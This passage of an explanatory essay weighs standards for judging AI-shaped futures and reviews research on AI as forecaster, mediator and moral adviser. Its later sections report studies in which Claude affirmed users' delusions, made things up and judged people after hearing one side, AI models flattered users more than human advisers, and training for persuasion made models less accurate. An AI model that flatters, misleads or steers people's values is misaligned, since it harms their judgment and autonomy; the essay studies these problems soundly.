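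The best long-run figures concern pay. According to *Resolving the automation paradox*, the share of US income going to workers fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues, using different data, describe the share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. If the first figures are right, people's economic position was weakening before chatbots existed, and a further fall would not necessarily be caused by AI.

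*Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026) discusses predictions that total employment could fall by 2035, a much gloomier outlook than that of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Such a fall would suggest that AI was replacing people and not just helping them. Showing that people were losing influence as well would also require evidence that governments and companies were giving them less attention.

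One incident from 2025 suggests that customers can still make a leading AI company reverse a decision. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company kept it available. Duvenaud sees this as a hint that people may campaign for AI systems to have more resources, but he concedes that it was not disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted.

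The closest thing to an early sign is the fall in human review at the company that He and colleagues studied. People there had less influence over the code than before, but managers could still have restored it by accepting slower work. A more worrying sign would be a company that tried to bring its reviewers back and found it could no longer compete, or a government that ignored a general strike because its revenue hardly changed.

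## Can a future nobody hoped for still be good?

To decide whether a world of thriving competitors would be a loss, Duvenaud needs a standard for judging futures that people today never hoped for. Forecasts can't provide one, and the obvious candidates all have serious faults.

Suppose that by 2080 nine in ten people in some country spend nearly all their lives in simulated worlds built by AI, while machines look after their bodies. They have friends, projects and adventures there, and almost all say they would not go back to the physical world. Few people in 2026 hope for this, but that doesn't settle whether it would be bad.

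### Why present hopes are a poor limit

A eutopia is a future that achieves most of the value that could be achieved. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that people from an earlier time would find it disturbing. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved but still find much of it disgusting and frightening. Each period seems normal only to people who are used to it. In a film from 1950 a man may slap a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set cats on fire for entertainment. Yudkowsky expects a successful future to unsettle people from today "because it is better".

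He tried this out by inventing a fictional world and adding any idea that offended him but was arguably good. Its people have got rid of science textbooks and avoid discussing science in public so they don't spoil it for others, as one might spoil the end of a film. To his surprise, the world attracted him more than anything he had seriously proposed. He began to wonder whether his earlier, safer visions were better suited to people who live in constant danger of death or injury than to people without that fear.

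Yudkowsky does not think shock is a sign of quality, because most possible changes make things worse and very few of the things that would disturb people are improvements. During his experiment, a handful of ideas he had made up himself began to change what he thought was good. He found the world he had imagined so seductive that he advised against imagining a better future in much detail. He might have been learning something about what is good or just talking himself into a new view.

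In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a future in which people have achieved everything they set out to do. They have developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth. Human labour is obsolete, and people have reached what he calls "post-instrumentality", in which their effort is not needed for any practical purpose. He compares them to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and has never considered what to do with it. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, explains that post-instrumentality goes beyond the end of work and scarcity, because AI could do better than people at almost anything they might try, including their own enrichment.

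Most hopes are for means to some other end, so they run out at this point. Someone who runs only to stay fit has no reason to run once a pill keeps them fit, and has to find out whether they ever liked running. Technology might also let people change what they like. According to the book's description in *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*, human nature would become entirely malleable. Bored people could then alter themselves to enjoy whatever they were doing, but their enjoyment would no longer show that they had chosen well.

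### What people want now

The simplest standard is what living people want. Polls and elections can roughly measure this, and a government that follows this standard cannot impose a future on people by claiming to know better. If most people today would reject the simulated country, it is a bad outcome by this standard, however happy its inhabitants are.

However, people's wishes depend on beliefs that may be false. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Someone who rejects the simulated country because they picture lonely people in dark rooms could be making the same mistake, if its inhabitants have closer friendships than people have now.

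People can also be wrong about morality. Yudkowsky points out that many people still remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's practices will horrify people later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He complains that most people who want to give AI a short list of moral principles never ask what would happen if the list were wrong. An AI that enforced majority opinion in a slave-owning society might have protected slavery forever.

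Someone who judges the future by present wishes can answer that people also want to be able to correct their mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly says in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024) that trying to influence future values need not mean locking in today's opinions, because people can leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. This is sensible, but it makes present wishes a weaker standard. If people also want to learn better, a poll taken in 2026 can't settle whether the simulated country is a mistake or a discovery.

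### What people will think of it afterwards

The people living in such a future might seem better judges of it, since they know what their lives are like. L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) explains why outsiders cannot just imagine those lives. Paul, a philosopher, uses the example of being offered the chance to become a vampire. No human knows what a vampire's life feels like, and descriptions don't help much, just as nobody could describe the colour of the sky to someone who had never seen colour. Becoming a vampire would also permanently change what the person cared about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches someone what it is like, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and changes what they care about in this way. She thinks that having a child, emigrating or joining the military can be transformative, and that people therefore can't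 make these choices by imagining their future lives.

So people in 2026 are in a poor position to say that simulated lives would feel empty. But Paul also doubts the judgment of those who have already changed. In her story, a friend who has become a vampire promises that the change is wonderful, but Paul suggests that Dracula's bite may have twisted what vampires desire. Carlsmith generalizes the point. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce someone with different values instead. If people accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

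Descendants' approval is worth even less if somebody designed them to approve. C. S. Lewis described this danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses in *On the abolition of man* (2024). Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, including earlier generations' power over later ones. Eventually one generation might learn enough psychology and biology to decide what all its descendants would value. A few "conditioners" would then have determined how those descendants used even the most marvellous machines.

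Lewis did not object to teaching children values. He thought traditional teachers passed on a morality they believed they also had to follow, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Since the conditioners would regard morality as something they could manufacture, they could not use it to decide what to manufacture, so Lewis expected them to fall back on their own impulses.

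Carlsmith thinks Lewis was right to worry but wrong about much else. Lewis argues that terrible things follow if there is no objective morality, but that isn't evidence that objective morality exists. Lewis also fails to distinguish changing a person's values from choosing which person will exist. Suppose Alice wants only paperclips. Breaking into her house and rewiring her brain to love joy would wrong her, but creating Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice would not wrong Bob. Bob's choices are still his own even if his creator predicted all of them. Parents also can't avoid shaping a small child, who may not yet have settled values for them to respect.

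This is a good defence of Bob's freedom, but his being glad to exist is not useful evidence that his creator chose well, because Alice would have been just as glad. Similarly, we can't learn anything from the inhabitants of the simulated country unless we know how they came to like it. If they tried it a few at a time, heard from people who had left, and could leave without losing a home or an income, their decision to stay is evidence that life there is good. If the company running the simulations had adjusted its customers' desires so that leaving never appealed to them, just as many would say they were happy, but their saying so would prove almost nothing.

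The more likely case is somewhere in between. A company might never touch anyone's brain but keep testing new versions of its worlds and selling whichever ones people stayed in longest, much as social media platforms learned to rank posts. A fast move into simulations would also make it harder to tell whether life there was better. Over sixty years, generations of people would live both ways and could compare them, but if nearly everyone moved within six years, very few people could judge the change independently.

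### What people would want if they knew more

In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton bases a person's good on what a fully informed version of that person would want for him, rather than on his present wishes or a convert's approval. Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A-plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly about means. He then asks what A-plus would want himself to seek if he were about to be in A's position. Something is good for A if it satisfies such an interest. What A-plus wants for his own situation is not the standard because his needs differ from A's. For instance, he has no use for more information, while A may badly need it.

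Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton says the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, which Lonnie-Plus's preference only reflects. On this account, someone can be wrong about their own good without anyone else having authority over it. Railton accepts that the account can also give unwelcome answers, since some people may by nature need rather unappetising things to flourish.

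Yudkowsky proposed a version for the whole of humanity. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, and he meant it as the starting aim for a superintelligence. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. He described three ways in which the extrapolation could become unreliable:

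- Spread means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on a decision that the person has not made yet.
- Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

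Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much stronger evidence for imposing something than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He was unsure whether to build this caution in from the start, since it could make a bad first design harder to replace. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the scheme, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down. He also warned people not to treat each other this way, and said that a politician who claims to know what someone really wants should not be believed while that person is still objecting.

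The main difficulty is that people can become better informed in many ways, which may lead to different answers. Railton raised this problem himself. Most people can say how Lonnie's wishes would change if he learned one more fact, and a long series of such steps might lead to Lonnie-Plus. But this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which Railton admitted was a big "if". Yudkowsky likewise allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. Learning can also create new wants as well as reveal old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares about an abstract puzzle. It would be odd to say that the hunter had wanted to solve the puzzle all along.

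Suppose Ana, a woman in 2026, is unsure whether she would want to live in the simulated country. One way to inform her is to teach her every fact about it without letting her enter. If Paul is right, she still won't know what living there is like. Another way is to let her live there for ten years and then decide. She will know more, but the ten years may have changed what she cares about. If she would stay out after learning the facts but choose the country after living there, then choosing between her two decisions requires knowing whether the ten years taught her something or merely trained her to like it, which is the question the standard was supposed to answer.

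It is still useful for ruling out bad futures. Both versions of Ana would probably reject a simulation whose inhabitants suffered without remembering it, or whose owner could switch it off for non-payment. Informed people who disagree about the best future could still reject many bad ones, so Yudkowsky's preference for preventing outcomes over imposing them seems right. They could also insist on keeping a way out until they understood more.

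### Hanson: human values have always drifted

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people ever had much control over what their descendants would value. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that their cultures have changed at roughly the pace of their technology and economies over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace is likely to increase more than fifty-fold within the next century or so. If all three assumptions are true, people's descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds powerful AI. Those descendants may also live alongside today's people and have more power.

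Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, so progress has depended partly on their ignorance. A public that now sees the future more clearly might keep voting against change until progress stops. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he urges people to free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become.

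One reply is that core values have drifted less than it seems. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an argument with Hanson in which another participant suggests that people's values about means have changed a lot, while core values, such as happiness, have changed little. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now. Historians could probably test parts of this disagreement, but the answer would depend on how broadly they defined happiness.

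Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right, and future humans would create a world that people today would find worthless even after full reflection, this would be a reason to steer more. Hanson says people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not make them more Greek, but Carlsmith thinks the better test is whether the Greeks would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations will care about.

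Hanson's argument is a strong reason not to assume that the future will be good as long as humans run it, but a much weaker reason to relax about AI. Carlsmith doubts that training AI systems to fit into a human economy will give them values close to human ones, and the faster change Hanson forecasts makes this problem worse. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson says that when change speeds up, people live through more of it, and older people have more reason to clash with younger and more powerful generations. Past drift in values may have been bearable because it was slow enough for parents to teach children most of what they cared about, and for children to argue back.

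### Sutton: AI may be a worthy heir

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, developed many of the methods by which AI systems learn from trial and error. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He argued that no single body runs the world or could get everyone to agree on how to run it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

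Sutton accepts that such a succession could go well or badly, but he encourages people to welcome it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it could improve it deliberately. He says people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong.

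Patel agreed with all four steps but did not share the comfort Sutton took from them. He said that Nazis were human too, but nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis because they were family. He added that a Russian in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was ruling badly and still wanted to know what kind of revolution it would be before supporting it. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. He called it aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way, since other people want different things and insisting would lead to conflict.

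Patel then compared AI to a child. Good parents don't decide that their son will be president, but they do teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, even though people disagree about what true morality is. Sutton largely accepted this, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. The public strongly dislikes the idea of handing the world over to AI, so a voluntary succession could not begin until many people had changed their minds.

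Sutton's four stages also do not show that later stages are better. The AIs' own approval could not show it either, because companies train AI systems to have particular values and could train them to approve. Much also depends on whether such systems can feel anything. Systems that feel nothing might fill the galaxy with achievements that no one enjoys. If they can feel, their interests matter too, and Carlsmith notes that even the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of sentient machines.

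Some people reject the demand for an impartial standard. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Alignment and succession* on the forum LessWrong, people may protect themselves and their lineage simply because they want to, without justifying it in objective terms. A commenter objects that some people might come to see an AI as their descendant through ordinary affection. Anyone who expects to feel this way in fifty years, without an AI having tricked or addicted them, could just as well accept the AI as a descendant now, but they would have good reason to wait. By then they would know much more about how companies had made the AIs so easy to love, and could see whether their affection survived that knowledge.

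## Can AI help people find good ends?

Someone who is unsure whether to accept AIs as humanity's heirs, or whether to move into a simulated world, might well ask an AI for advice. Clark and others who accept the speed of AI progress are relying on that advice being good. If AI improves people's choices as quickly as it gives them new options, it matters much less that human thought does not speed up by itself.

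To choose well, people have to foresee what each option would lead to, reach agreement with others who want something different, work out what is worth wanting, and act on their decision. AI systems already match the best people at one kind of foresight, and they have done well as mediators in experiments. There is much less evidence that they improve people's values or help institutions act.

### Foreseeing consequences

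Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments for bots, programs that search the news and use language models to estimate how likely an event is. In the first months of 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other 198, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

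If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave the event and p is the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which is roughly the difference between giving 49 per cent and 60 per cent to something that then happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their latest average at −0.26. That is the difference between 59.8 and 60 per cent, and far too small to tell from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but nine had done so in the spring.

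The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction, and ForecastBench is the institute's own test. Dominus (2026) raises a good objection to part of this conclusion in *The Copier Line*. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price with them. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard by August, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it. A market price already combines what many people know, so an AI that stays close to it can look like a superforecaster without predicting anything itself. Metaculus' bots, by contrast, could not copy the professionals they competed against.

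These results would have surprised most people two years ago, but they concern events a few months away in a fairly stable world. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for predicting next month's petrol price, but it would be bad advice in a decade that contained a century of change, when people would most need the forecasts. Testing Duvenaud's models trained only on old text might eventually show how well AI predicts over decades.

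People who want to steer AI progress also need to predict what would happen if they acted differently, and those predictions are hard to test, even over short periods. Suppose a government asks whether banning AI companions for children would make them less lonely as adults. If it passes the ban, nobody will see how the same children would have grown up without it, so no forecasting tournament can score predictions of that outcome. Researchers could compare countries with and without a ban, but they would have to wait about twenty years for an answer.

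### Reaching agreement

Reaching agreement often takes longer than making a good forecast. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the example of how the United States decides who gets a donated kidney. Patients, doctors and other members of the public helped rewrite the rules, and doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to speed up part of this work. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in a study of 5,734 people. It works as follows:

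1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express what the group has in common.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these predictions as votes in an election.
4. The members vote on the drafts that did best and criticise the winner. The system then writes new drafts that respond to their criticisms, and the members vote again.

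Each question takes about fifteen minutes. About 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements, and participants rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group, and its revised statements gave them more.

People can prefer the same statement without settling their dispute. Those who disagree about the simulated country might all endorse a statement that nobody should enter it against their will, and still not know whether to allow the country at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A system that searches for words everyone will accept could hide a disagreement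 that people need to have.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation between people who were angry with each other, or acting as if they were. Each of the 164 participants played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Pairs had either no mediator, an AI mediator, or a human mediator recruited online. Participants divided 100 points among the issues by importance. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, while the buyer had 57 points on the refund and only 14 on keeping the review up. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the two get a combined 53 points on these issues. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review, they get 87. A good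 mediator helps angry people notice such trades.

The AI mediators suggested more trades than the human ones and were significantly better at reducing negative emotion. There was only marginal evidence that they also led to better deals in disputes where the two sides had more to gain by trading. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show that AI is better than a professional. The buyer was also always an AI system, so Hale and Gratch tested only whether AI could calm one person in each dispute.

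AI mediators can also handle far more people than human mediators can. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a contested piece of land. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Their time remains a bottleneck even when AI speeds up the mediation. *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the bottleneck, but people would no longer do most of what deliberating together involves.

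### Working out what is worth wanting

A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and people can vote down a statement they dislike, but nobody has a comparable test for advice about values. Researchers therefore mostly measure whether AI's moral advice changes people's minds, which tells them little about whether the advice improves people's thinking.

AI advice can change how people answer moral dilemmas. In the first of three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people everyday dilemmas with advice on each. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. An AI system wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale, participants advised to be selfish gave answers about 13 points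 more selfish than those advised to be generous. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI but were no more likely to follow his advice.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, talked with an AI adviser, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. Landes and colleagues made the adviser absurd for half of them. It told one participant, who had asked about lazy teammates, to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this adviser very badly. Yet when it then gave them sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, they changed their answers as much as people whose adviser had been good all along. Selfish advice shifted answers by an average of 22 points and generous advice by 15.

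Landes and colleagues care about why people change their minds. Someone who is convinced by the reasons in a piece of advice learns something they can use again, while someone who defers gets only the conclusion. In the third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although obviously bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. This suggests that many people check only whether advice sounds all right. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that advice didn't need an argument to influence people. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice with reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans, while unexplained advice had less effect. But some of those participants explained in interviews that the AI was intellectually superior and free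 of emotional bias, which sounds more like deference than like weighing an argument.

Everett and a co-author had earlier found, in four studies with 2,604 people, a significant aversion to AI moral advisers compared with human ones. So people may say they distrust such advice but still follow it when they receive it, which makes public scepticism a weaker protection than it seems.

These experiments don't rule out AI helping people reason about ends. An AI adviser might ask people what they care about, point out where their wishes conflict, and describe a view they had not considered. By Railton's standard, it would succeed if it moved them towards what they would want if they knew more. But in the laptop experiments, AI moved people towards selfishness at least as easily as towards generosity, and these shifts cannot both be improvements.

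### Acting on the answer

Public bodies often ask citizens what they want and then take no visible action. Weinberg thinks AI could make this easier to detect by comparing what citizens recommended with what a legislature later enacted. But Weinberg mainly argues that governments cannot yet use such tools responsibly. The technology for large-scale public discussion already exists, while most parliaments and city councils lack staff who can evaluate it. They buy it from private companies and rarely use their right to inspect it.

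An official with no time to read 10,000 comments has to trust the summary. Suppose 200 comments warn that a new transport plan would harm one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary could fold these into a general point about "community impact", and neither the official nor the residents would easily find out. Weinberg recommends showing people how the system classified their comments, letting them object, and testing whether summaries preserve minority views before a government relies on them. These arguments are about what could go wrong, not how often it does. Still, they are a reason to doubt that better advice would lead to better decisions without a lot of slow institutional work.

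Individuals can act on advice much more quickly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included Duvenaud and researchers at Anthropic. In about one conversation in 5,500, they found signs that someone had acted on Claude's words in a way that did not fit their own values. Typically the person had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and soon regretted it. Some felt that the message was not really their own. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not go back and tell it.

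### Flattery and persuasion

Sharma and colleagues mainly looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not express their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. The risk was highest where people were deciding how to live. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential to disempower, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

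Claude seldom introduced a false idea itself. Usually the user suggested something, Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the user built on its agreement. In conversations about right and wrong, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude confidently judged the people involved after hearing only one side, and users rarely argued.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower them, and to those in which they had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only where people showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often because by then they regretted it. These ratings matter because companies train AI systems partly on what people say they prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that learns to score responses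 as human raters would and so guides training. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to get it to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as ones picked at random, which suggests that training on such a model might not make the problem worse but would not fix it.

Experiments on flattery suggest the same. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

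AI can strengthen the views people already have by flattering them, but it can also persuade them of new ones. In the three experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, made little difference. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue did so by up to 27 per cent. The most effective approach was to give people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI can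 beat human experts at persuasion.

The same ability can correct people's beliefs. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, a reduction that had not changed significantly two months later. The Habermas Machine also changed people's views, and few would object to that. So AI's ability to change minds is no argument against using it as an adviser. But people often cannot tell whether an AI adviser is helping them think or steering them toward a conclusion, and they may prefer one that flatters them.

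### Years of reliance

Most participants in these experiments used the AI once or a few times, and two months is a long follow-up for this field. But those who accept fast progress propose that people consult AI about their most important choices for the rest of their lives.

A small influence could grow or fade over that time. Someone whose AI adviser nudges them slightly towards selfishness on every question might have changed a great deal after ten years. Or they might learn the adviser's habits and discount them, as people do with a relative who always recommends the same thing. A one-off experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Sharma and colleagues could not either, because they did not follow people from one conversation to the next. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, they found that potential disempowerment became more common between late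 2024 and late 2025. But they could not tell whether the models had changed, more vulnerable people had begun to use them, or users had become more willing to confide.

People might also lose the ability to manage without the adviser. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that citizens' assemblies produce recommendations but also exercise people's ability to think and decide together, which people keep only by using it. Sharma and colleagues make a useful distinction. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but they can still get where they want to go. Handing over forecasting might be like this, since anyone can check a forecaster's record. Judging what is worth wanting seems different, because people need that skill to notice that an adviser has begun to lead them astray.

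Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years and comparing heavy AI users with people who don't use AI. The comparison will become harder as AI use spreads. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and people who still avoid AI in a few years will probably differ from everyone else in many other ways.

### Who trains the adviser?

Ana, who could not decide whether to enter the simulated country, might ask an AI adviser trained by the company that runs the simulations. The adviser might tell her nothing false and still describe the friendships there more vividly than the reasons people leave. If she asked whether she could trust it, the answer would come from the same company's system. She could ask a rival's system, which would help if the rival had different interests, but would help less if both companies had trained their systems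 to win the approval of similar users, since both might then tell her what she seemed to want to hear.

This circularity is older than AI. Parents, priests and newspapers all shape the people they advise, and nobody chooses their values from a neutral starting point. AI differs mainly in scale. A bad teacher misleads a few hundred pupils, and other teachers may correct the mistakes, but when a company retrains a popular model, its advice to hundreds of millions of people changes within days.

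Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. The company hopes that AI can help civilisation become wiser and better at correcting its mistakes, and that Claude will help people reflect in ways they would endorse. Because the document is public, outsiders can object to these aims and compare them with what Claude does. But Anthropic still decides what counts as wise, and a stated aim is not evidence that training has achieved it. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from taking over people's judgment.

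Companies could let the public help choose the aims. Weinberg describes Anthropic's experiments with a "collective" constitution as promising but still at an early stage. Public participation would give more people influence, though someone would still have to choose the participants, write the questions and use the answers in training.

People can partly avoid this circularity when they can check an adviser against something it does not control. Metaculus scores forecasts against what happens. The Habermas Machine's predictions of how people will vote can be checked against their actual votes. Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models, then compared its judgments with those of human raters. More than 95 per cent were within one step on a four-step scale. The only such check on advice about ultimate ends is people's own considered judgment,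 which the adviser may be changing. So AI is most trustworthy when it helps people with means and agreements and least trustworthy when it tells them what to want, although the case for accepting speed depends most on its being trustworthy there.

### Which decisions can wait?

Better AI advisers may come, and it would be foolish to settle every hard question before they do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when waiting makes sense. They agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of our other problems, but they reject the common view that it would solve all of them and that everything therefore depends on alignment. People can wait to decide what to do with other solar systems, for example, as long as nobody claims them in the meantime.

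But some problems will arrive before AI can give good enough advice about them. An AI system might help someone design a new weapon years before any system could give trustworthy advice on how governments should control it. There is no reason to expect AI to develop abilities in the order people need them, and experiments so far suggest that it is becoming persuasive before it becomes wise.

Other problems will come later but need work beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power once AI can do most of what people do. No country or company now knows who will be ahead by then, so each has some reason to want protection in case it loses. Once one of them has a decisive lead, it has little reason to sign, however good its advisers are. Similarly, a slow institution, such as a parliament that needs ten years to change how it works, has to start changing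 before the intelligence explosion begins.

They therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group controls the most capable AI, and to begin work on the rights of digital beings and on property in space. They also want people to build and test AI tools for forecasting, making deals and giving advice before the fastest change begins, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use them. This last proposal conflicts to some extent with Weinberg's, since Weinberg's audits and certificates would slow governments down. The conflict is smaller for tools whose results people can check. A ministry could start using AI forecasts tomorrow and compare them with what happens, but it could not check an AI adviser's answer about what kind of society to aim for in the same way.

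MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI's effect on how well society reasons among the challenges to prepare for. People cannot leave this challenge to future systems, because how companies train and sell AI advisers now will affect whether anyone can recognise good advice later.

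## How narrow is the target, and can a wrong turn be corrected?

If nearly every rich and safe future were about as good as the best one, people could manage without very good advice about what to aim for. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few futures come close to the best. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) begins by supposing that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, its future will be 10 per cent as good as the best it could realistically achieve. Removing every threat to survival would then add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future after survival as good as possible would add 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

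These figures are close to MacAskill's own estimates. He does not conclude that people should stop working against extinction, because improving an already good future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. But his comparison depends on the 10 per cent figure, which is surprisingly low for a future where humanity has avoided disaster.

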